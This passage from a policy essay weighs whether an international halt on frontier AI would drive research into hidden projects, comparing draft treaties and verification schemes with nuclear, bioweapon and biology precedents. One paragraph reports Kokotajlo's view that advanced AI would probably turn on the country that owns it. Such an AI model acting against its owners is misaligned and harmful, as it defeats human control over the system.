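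After a complete halt, the frontier stops moving, so even a slow hidden project can eventually pass it. A project that starts g months behind and moves at a fraction f of the old pace reaches the frontier after g/f months. Starting six months behind, it would take five years at a tenth of the old pace, or 18 months at a third. If everyone else had continued at full speed, it would never have caught up. A project that starts with a leading laboratory's model is at the frontier from the first day.

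This objection is serious because slow hidden research can still succeed eventually. How much it matters depends on how hard it is to get beyond the frontier. According to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an October 2026 article in Mint by members of a research group that favours a pause, anyone who wanted to train a model significantly beyond OpenAI's Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world throughout that the chips were being used for something else. The group would stop production of chips suitable for training and allow chips that can only run approved models. It thinks such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

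A halt that controls chips but not research could put a frontier training run within reach of a hidden project fairly quickly. Suppose a run needs 300,000 chips today. If better algorithms keep cutting the requirement threefold each year, the same run will need about 11,000 chips after three years. If progress slows to a third of that pace, as in the guess about the 500 researchers, it will still need 100,000. Barnett cites estimates of past algorithmic progress that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, the run would need only 5,000 chips after one year.

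A hidden project would not become dangerous just by passing the best public model, since a slightly better model might give its owner little power. But Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. If the project built a model that could do AI research on its own, it could continue much faster with the chips it already had. An earlier halt would leave a hidden project further from that point.

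Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that a state hiding 1.5% of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and argues that the legal projects should use the agreement to make progress before then. In the 2030s, they would build AI at about the level of the best human experts, then pause and use it for safety research. But a hidden project could copy whatever the legal ones published and, if it got ahead, could try to seize their much larger data centres.

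The MIRI post discusses a smaller exception to a halt. International authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they thought a cheater might have, to learn how far the cheater could have got. Its author has mixed feelings about the idea because the authorities would be doing the research the treaty is meant to prevent.

The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would succeed under Plan A at less than 10%, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. One reader objected that China would benefit from signing and cheating even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow America down. But China would get that benefit from signing even if it didn't cheat, so a hidden project is worth adding only for its own chance of success. A government that wanted superintelligence badly enough might still accept a chance that small,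 unless the consequences of getting caught were severe.

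## The argument for halting only under a verified agreement

A government that expects others to cheat can refuse to halt, or it can offer to halt if everyone lets inspectors in. Scher and colleagues want the conditional halt. They doubt that countries could simply volunteer their chips for monitoring, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding some. On this view, countries should use an agreement to address displacement rather than give up on an agreement because of it.

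Some simple arithmetic shows what verification can do. Suppose a government gives a score of a to a world where it and its rival both halt, b to a world where both race, and c to a world where it halts and the rival secretly carries on. If q is its confidence that the rival would really stop, it prefers halting to racing when

q × a + (1 − q) × c > b

Suppose, with invented scores, that a government rates a joint halt at 10, a race at 4 and halting alone at 0. It then needs to be more than 40% confident that its rival will halt too. If it fears a race less and rates it at 8, it needs to be more than 80% confident. Good verification raises that confidence and makes the government's own cheating less attractive, because the rival would probably notice. But it does little to change how a government rates a race against a joint halt, so one that prefers a race won't sign, however good the inspectors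 are.

### Starting with the chips

The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that most proposals concentrate on compute because frontier training needs a huge amount of it and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The compute needed for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that verifiers must control any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement. They give verifiers three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure that all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight proposals and found that most of the detail concerned monitored chips. This is a problem for anyone who wants verification to address the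 worry that a halt would drive research out of sight, since a covert state programme would probably depend on chips that its government never declared.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 sets limits of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP on new training runs. It also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty can't take those models back, but it can limit how much people improve them. The team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

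Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would have to announce any chip transfer two weeks ahead. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

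Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer would have to show the technical body all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only methods from an approved list. A new method would be evidence that someone had been doing restricted research, so the inspections might also catch some of the research that needs few chips.

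The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council, which other powers could join later. Its decisions would need every member's agreement. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If the two governments could not agree, the existing limits would stay in force. This is useful in a halt, but it also means that either government could block a lower threshold after better algorithms made the old one dangerous.

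Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. They could keep using their own chips under supervision, which the draft presents as a reason to join. Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips and its status is sensitive for China, so the draft suggests that Taiwan accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting the forbidden project.

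The halt might last for decades. One condition for ending it could be that alignment researchers have been solving problems successfully for years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for this, so they propose building up to it, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course but does not predict it. Rodriguez and Cox report that the group gives it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance.

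The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, as Astral Codex Ten explains. They would then track down existing chips, using customer records for those outside the giant data centres, and move nearly all of them to licensed sites that the other side's auditors could enter. Other auditors at the chip factories would check that new chips went to the same sites. The authors estimate that the governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. That estimate can't be as precise as it sounds, since *Additional research for Plan A* describes the group's modelling of covert projects as a best guess and says that team members' intuitions differed.

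Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify its compliance. There would be no global regulator. Until the pause in the mid-2030s, the two governments would limit the speed of AI development by agreeing on a ceiling on AI capabilities and raising it together.

The two designs treat the publication of research in opposite ways. MIRI's draft would ban publishing or teaching prohibited research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he wants companies to publish essentially everything about how they train models, so that outsiders can check whether they are being careful. Covert projects could read it too. Plan A would allow this, but it is meant to make most progress depend on larger amounts of compute, which a covert project would lack.

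Kokotajlo also worries about what happens if the deal collapses. The world would have far more chips by then, so a new race would go faster than the old one. Under Plan A, the data centres that countries built after signing would be destroyed if the deal failed. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Each side could then destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own.

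### Comparing the thresholds

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set thresholds. These are MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Plan A was not among the eight. The chip counts in brackets are based on an assumed 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100.

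| Proposal | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans clusters above | Licenses or monitors clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No limit given | No limit given | No limit given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
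| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

The strictest ban on training sets its compute threshold a thousand times lower than the loosest. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, developers would make up that difference in a little over six years. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would then allow models as good as those that take 10^27 FLOP today. A low threshold therefore delays more capable models, and a ban on algorithmic research lengthens the delay.

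The cluster limits also differ in how quickly they would let a developer reach the training limit. Running at 40% of peak speed, the largest cluster that *A Narrow Path* permits would need about eight years to reach that proposal's training limit of 10^27 FLOP. The largest that *Keep the Future Human* permits would need less than ten months, so the second proposal relies much more on inspectors noticing what a legal data centre is doing.

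Low limits are also harder to verify, because many more people can violate them and verifiers have to find much smaller clusters. MIRI's team expects its limit of 16 chips to be challenging to enforce. Someone who thinks only giant training runs are dangerous can choose a higher threshold, which is much easier to verify.

### Amodei's staged plan

Amodei would start with the companies and leave a global agreement until last. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three stages he proposed in September 2026. First, every frontier company would let outside evaluators check its training processes as well as its finished models, on the terms Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with governments helping where the law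 is an obstacle. Only then would democratic governments try to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states. In the meantime, he would restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

On November 30 Amodei added an outline for American legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators and set safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Amodei said Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but he still opposes a general pause.

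Embedded evaluators would be a good defence against unannounced work inside a company. Someone who works in the building is more likely to hear about a secret training run than an inspector who reads the electricity meter. But evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would learn nothing about a military programme or a laboratory in another country, and Amodei leaves those to his last stage.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Dario Amodei's plan rests on a belief that companies can make the risks acceptable through good operational practice and moderate caution. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how safe development can be made, which better verification would not settle.

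Kokotajlo has moved closer to Amodei on what should happen first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match the rules. He believes Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slower American research would slow them too. This would give some protection against research moving abroad during negotiations, but less and less as Chinese laboratories learned to make their own discoveries.

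### How soon the checks could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a breakthrough or on much trust between rivals. Koopmanschap and Barten list the report's methods, which include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on and around the chips, and visits to chip factories.

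Serious work on verification has hardly begun. Friedman points out that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Yet the scenario goes from prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. Money is probably not the obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

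An agreement does not have to wait until all the verification devices are ready. MIRI's draft relies on inspectors who stay at the sites until better tools are ready, and it requires owners to switch off any chips that nobody can verify. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a complete shutdown would work as a last resort. It would also be expensive, and companies would have a strong motive to lobby against the treaty while their chips stood idle.

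None of this helps with chips that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, and they warn that disputes over sovereignty may stop verification before technical limits do.

### Refusing inspectors, or sending spies

A state has honest reasons to keep foreigners out of its data centres, which may contain military secrets, customers' private data or a company's most valuable methods. Friedman thinks China is especially ill-suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure of military work. He also objects to calling Plan A "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. Each government would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the original declarations of chips and the other side's promise not to use inspections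 for spying.

MIRI's draft deals with this by giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on automated devices there. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data away from a training site. Scher and colleagues admit that countries might consider different rules for different sites unfair. A more serious difficulty is that a government planning to cheat would have a strong reason to classify the site it cared about as sensitive.

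The approved list of methods would make spying less rewarding. Developers could use only techniques that the technical body already knew, so an inspector who read their code should find few new ideas to steal. Under Plan A, companies would publish their methods anyway. Military secrets, customers' data and the models themselves would still need protection. The United States also has more to lose at the start, because its companies are ahead, and the draft states that it would give up this lead.

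Governments have often let in outside inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear material, checks over 700 facilities and has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits to each other's weapons sites in the first few years after the START I treaty took effect in 1994. As Scher and colleagues acknowledge, such examples show that governments can agree to inspections but do not guarantee that inspections of AI would work.

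### Whether governments would sign and stay

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but can't give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He thinks there may be no bargain that both governments would want. Washington will object to a deal that lets Chinese companies catch up, and Beijing will see one that preserves a decisive American lead as a way of holding China down. In the arithmetic above, both governments have to score a joint halt higher than a race, but terms that raise one government's score tend to lower the other's.

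The first Chinese reactions to Amodei's plan fit this fairly well. China worries that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it catching up, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto Romero quotes a similar accusation from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Washington is defending its "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei's chip restrictions make the suspicion easy to understand.

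*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, doubts that China would see enough need to accept such an invasive agreement. The United States is perhaps eight months ahead in AI models, but China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not expect to lose. Kokotajlo replied that the party falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal. He conceded that his argument for China's interest would be weaker if China caught up, but said that American interest would then grow.

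In the United States, President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that the public is much keener, with four in five Americans wanting the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to proceed, but overriding a veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. He is more hopeful about tighter export controls, which have support in both parties and which he thinks would strengthen America's position in treaty talks. The controls might also confirm China's suspicions, unless Washington offered to relax them as part of the deal, as Friedman suggests.

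Even a signed agreement might not last. Friedman cites the Plan A team's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, the agreement would have about a 27% chance of avoiding both outcomes for 20 years and a 14% chance of avoiding them for 30. This is a much bigger problem for MIRI's plan, which might need decades, than for a plan meant to finish the dangerous part by 2040. Astral Codex Ten gives the fear of collapse as the main reason Plan A does not go more slowly, and cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years.

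Under Plan A, the threat to destroy each other's data centres is meant to keep governments in the agreement. Friedman fears it could instead undermine the agreement, because a government that expected an attack might strike first, or destroy valuable equipment during a false alarm. *Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that a rival's AI was becoming dangerous. The essay also criticises Plan A for having no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario, the two presidents at one point argue and threaten each other over whether to ban a new training method. Kokotajlo answered that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to propose something better.

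A halt would leave governments with fewer such disputes to settle than a managed race would. Under MIRI's draft, the limits stay in place if the parties disagree. Under Plan A, the two governments would have to keep agreeing on how fast to go, and they could disagree over every increase.

Friedman would begin with narrow promises, limited inspections of civilian data centres, crisis hotlines and concessions that either side could reverse. These steps are fairly close to the early stages that Scher and colleagues propose, though Friedman treats something like Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. They disagree about whether there is time for this gradual approach. Scher and colleagues warn that every year of delay spreads more chips around the world and makes verification harder.

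### The nuclear comparison

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues from the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. The treaty recognised five nuclear powers, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. Free Beacon mainly credits American power for keeping the number so low. Most allies did without nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them, and the treaty did not deter states such as North Korea and Pakistan.

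Scher and colleagues say that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. Its four failures were India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined and then left. Because three of the four were never bound by the treaty, MIRI's draft tries to keep chips from outsiders as well as inspect members.

This reply is only partly reassuring. Nine nuclear powers may count as a success because people once feared there would be many more, but MIRI's team considers a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, a treaty with the same record would have failed four times. It could still have gained decades for alignment work, so the comparison weakens the hope of preventing superintelligence for good more than the hope of delaying it.

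Kokotajlo thinks the comparison also leaves out a motive for restraint. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, but he believes advanced AI probably would under present conditions. A government that agreed with him would want to avoid building it even if no one were watching. Free Beacon's point about allies supports a similar conclusion, since those countries held back because they felt safe without nuclear weapons.

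Free Beacon also says that a treaty would come too late, because hackers already use freely available models and no sensible leader would give up advanced defensive tools. This is a better argument against a ban on using AI than against MIRI's draft, which lets people keep running the models they have. Under a halt, however, defenders would be limited to those models, while anyone with a covert project might gain a better one.

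### Privacy and power

Verification gives governments new powers over people who have done nothing wrong. *Is it Actually a Deal?* raises concerns about the surveillance in Plan A because monitors would have physical access to almost everything that passes through an AI system. If most businesses, engineers and politicians come to rely on AI, a government could read their plans. Plan A reserves some compute for services that keep no record of their users' requests, but only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would have the full guarantee. The essay finds nothing that would make either government honour that guarantee.

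Kokotajlo replied that Plan A could still work with much more private use, and that the alternatives would be worse for privacy because fewer companies and countries would control the best AI. Another commenter, unconvinced, argued that for any plan that limits the power of those who carry it out, there is a very similar plan without the limits, which the governments in charge would prefer. Although rival governments have good reason to inspect each other's data centres, they have little reason to protect each other's citizens.

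MIRI's draft raises a different privacy problem, since it would track researchers and restrict what they may study. The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse this, and suggests narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. It also argues that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or impossible will see a definite loss of freedom in return for protection against something that may never happen.

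Restrictions on research could also hide mistakes. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader called for laws that would let only people with a security clearance see advanced AI research. A reply on behalf of the project said such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter noted that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the first reader had proposed, both governments would learn of any extremely efficient method and could use it in secret.

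Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the team thinks monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible.

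## What happened when other research and weapons tests were halted

No government has yet halted AGI research, so evidence on whether a halt would drive it out of sight has to come from other fields. Nuclear testing is the best documented, because people can count individual explosions.

### The moratorium of 1958–61

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed people around the world. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a test ban in Geneva on October 31, 1958, and stopped testing while they negotiated. All three ran extensive series of tests in the two months beforehand, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

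The nuclear testing moratorium lasted nearly three years and had no inspectors. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began its largest test series yet, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. The US government had not even let its laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for a test.

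So the moratorium stopped the explosions, which were hard to hide, but not the easily hidden design work. The government that kept preparing gained an advantage over the one that held back. France never joined the moratorium and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. Soviet negotiators accused the Americans of dragging out the talks so that research for NATO could reach France.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

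The American, Soviet and British leaders apparently wanted to ban every kind of nuclear test. Each country could detect explosions in the atmosphere or the ocean from far away by their sound, radio waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground explosion gives off little except seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would spy. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory and later lowered its request to eight to ten, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept only two or three. The two sides also disagreed about how much to rely on automatic seismic stations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

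On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty created no inspection body. Each government would rely on its "national technical means", which were the satellites, sensors and other tools it could use without the others' help.

The gap had a military reason as well as a verification one. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that an extensive underground programme continued, according to Richards and Zavales. The United States already knew how to run one. It carried out its first fully contained underground test in 1957 and had tested only underground since November 1962 (Norris and Cochran, *United States Nuclear Tests*, 1994).

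The counts below are totals of the three signatories' figures in a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*.

| American, Soviet and British tests | Above ground or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–62 | 453 | 93 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| 1964–92 | 0 | 1,199 |

The three countries carried out 508 tests in the ten years before 1963 and 566 in the ten years after it. By this measure, the treaty changed where they tested but did not reduce how often.

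But none of the treaty's three original parties is known to have tested in the atmosphere again. France and China, which refused to sign, carried out 69 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Underground tests were also much smaller. Norris and Cochran estimate that American tests released 180 megatons in total, about 141 of them in the atmosphere, which works out at an average of roughly 650 kilotons for an atmospheric test and less than 50 for an underground one. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thought the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

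The negotiators banned only what they could check, so the weapons laboratories broke no rules when they moved to work that couldn't be checked. A halt that limited large AI training runs but not small experiments would encourage AI developers to shift their work in the same way.

### How pessimism about detection delayed a full ban

The experts who advised against an underground test ban greatly overestimated how many earthquakes could be mistaken for nuclear tests. In 1959 Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that each year between 100 and 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, it was clear that the true number was about zero.

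One mistake was in the formula that related the size of an explosion to the tremor it caused. Romney appears to have used

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

where m is the seismic magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and the logarithm is to base 10. A tremor of magnitude 4.75 then corresponds to a 19-kiloton explosion. But rock differs from place to place. At what became the main Soviet test site, later measurements gave

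m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

so the same tremor would come from an explosion of only 2.5 kilotons. A limit that the Americans thought would let the Soviet Union test bombs of up to 19 kilotons would have been much stricter.

The early experts also tried to identify explosions from a single clue, whether the first seismic wave pushed the ground up or down, but background noise often hid the direction. In the 1960s, seismologists found a much better clue by comparing surface waves with waves that travel through the Earth's interior. When the interior waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large as an explosion's.

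People also worried about cheating. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that a large underground cavity could weaken a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An official panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. When the United States tried to test the idea, it budgeted $3.2 million and a year for a cavity that would hold a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 the project had exceeded that budget without starting to build the cavity, even though it did not have to keep anything secret.

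By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. The experts had started with data from only one contained underground explosion, and they learned most of what they needed from the tests the treaty did not stop. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that a ban is impossible to verify, especially when hardly anyone has tried. However, estimates for AI may not be wrong in the same direction.

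Better detection did not produce a full ban by itself. Governments kept testing for more than 20 years after seismologists could have policed the ban discussed in 1963. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the late 1970s governments briefly returned to the idea of a comprehensive treaty. In 1986 American seismologists set up three stations near the main Soviet test site under a private agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, as Fieldhouse and Norris describe in *Nuclear explosions*. Multilateral negotiations on a comprehensive treaty resumed only in 1994, after Russia and the United States had stopped testing.

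The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, with a network of 170 seismic stations and other sensors to support it. Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists only ten tests since then, by India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which has signed the treaty. It is still not in force because nine key states have not ratified it.

Very small nuclear tests remain hard to verify. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Landay, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an American official accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test in June 2020 and using a cavity to muffle it. China denied it. The treaty's monitoring organisation had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, but its network can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller. The organisation said it could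 not determine their cause from these data alone. Nobody can use the treaty's procedures for settling such disputes until it enters into force, according to EFE's *CTBTO confirma que hubo dos detonaciones en 2020 en China*. *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast*, in The Straits Times, reports that the United States set off conventional explosives underground in September 2026 to improve its detection of small nuclear tests.

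### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons but had no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was among the first signatories of the Biological Weapons Convention. Over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that used modern genetics to develop weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the whole Soviet programme at its height. The programme became much larger after the ban, while the United States had given up its own after renouncing biological weapons in 1969.

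Foreign governments had one big clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The question remained open until after the Cold War, when Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped the victims' movements and showed in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

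Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then it had been growing for about 15 years. Its buildings were big enough to see, but they looked much like vaccine or drug factories, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave no one the right to inspect them.

This is probably the most worrying precedent for an AI treaty, because a government signed a ban, expanded the forbidden work and kept most of the details secret for well over a decade. It is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors, since the ban had none.

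### Iraq's undeclared nuclear work

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They checked the material Iraq had declared. Iraqi scientists carried out secret weapons research in other buildings at the same centre, where the inspectors did not go.

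Much of this work followed Israel's 1981 bombing of a reactor at Tuwaitha, which Israel feared would produce material for weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted Iraq to begin a covert weapons programme. It also pushed Iraq towards enriching uranium, a slower and more difficult method. Iraq became more determined and hid its work better, but it still had no bomb ten years later.

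Outsiders discovered the full extent of Iraq's nuclear programme only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to accept much more intrusive inspections. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* reports that the target list at the start of the war included two nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than 20. They had help from a defector, and in June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

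In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, including to places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. Inspections in Iraq had shown that visits to declared sites can create false confidence. An AI agreement that inspected only registered data centres would have the same weakness.

### Three pauses in biology

In July 1974 a group of leading American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared the work might create dangerous microbes. The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the experiments with safety precautions.

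Berg later wrote that all researchers had observed the moratorium. It was short, scientists had proposed it themselves, and they could expect to resume the work soon. Biologists also knew a good deal about the work in other laboratories, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

The safety rules that followed the moratorium displaced more research than the moratorium itself had. American guidelines required the highest level of containment for work with human genes. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to Porton Down, a British military research site with a suitable laboratory, to try to clone the human insulin gene. A year earlier, researchers in San Francisco had used a piece of DNA in their insulin work before the authorities had approved it, and the journal Science reported the violation within months. Both groups were competing to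 be first, and a delay could have lost them the race.

The second pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, about half of which later received permission to continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a review process for the riskiest proposals.

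Nobody seems to have measured how much of this research moved to other countries or funders. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is often cited as an example, but it is poor evidence of displacement. Researchers there made hybrid bat coronaviruses with some American money, but the grant began before the pause, and in 2016 American officials decided that the pause didn't cover the planned experiments. The case does show how much depends on the definition of the forbidden work, and a halt on "frontier AI research" would have the same problem.

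Researchers have measured the effects of the third restriction more carefully. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private money. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick, in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (2006), found that the American share of papers in the field fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. This does not prove that work moved abroad, because other countries might have expanded their research anyway.

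In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated how much stem-cell research American scientists would have produced without the federal restrictions. Actual output was 35–40% below that level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the later recovery came mainly from elite American universities and from scientists who worked with foreign partners. New funders also appeared, including California, where voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004. President Obama removed the main federal restrictions in 2009.

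The stem-cell policy is a good example of partial displacement. It delayed the field somewhat in the United States, and then researchers with enough money or the right contacts got around it. They did so openly because the work was still legal, so the policy is weak evidence of how many scientists would have continued if they had risked prison.

### The missing physics papers

Secrecy can attract attention. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library to look for reactions to a discovery about nuclear fission that he had helped make. He found none, and he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission and that the best-known researchers had apparently stopped publishing altogether. Flyorov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

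He was right. American physicists had begun holding back their papers in 1940. Historians disagree about how much his letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already obtained British reports on the bomb. He also could not learn from the missing papers where the work was, how large it was or how close it was to success.

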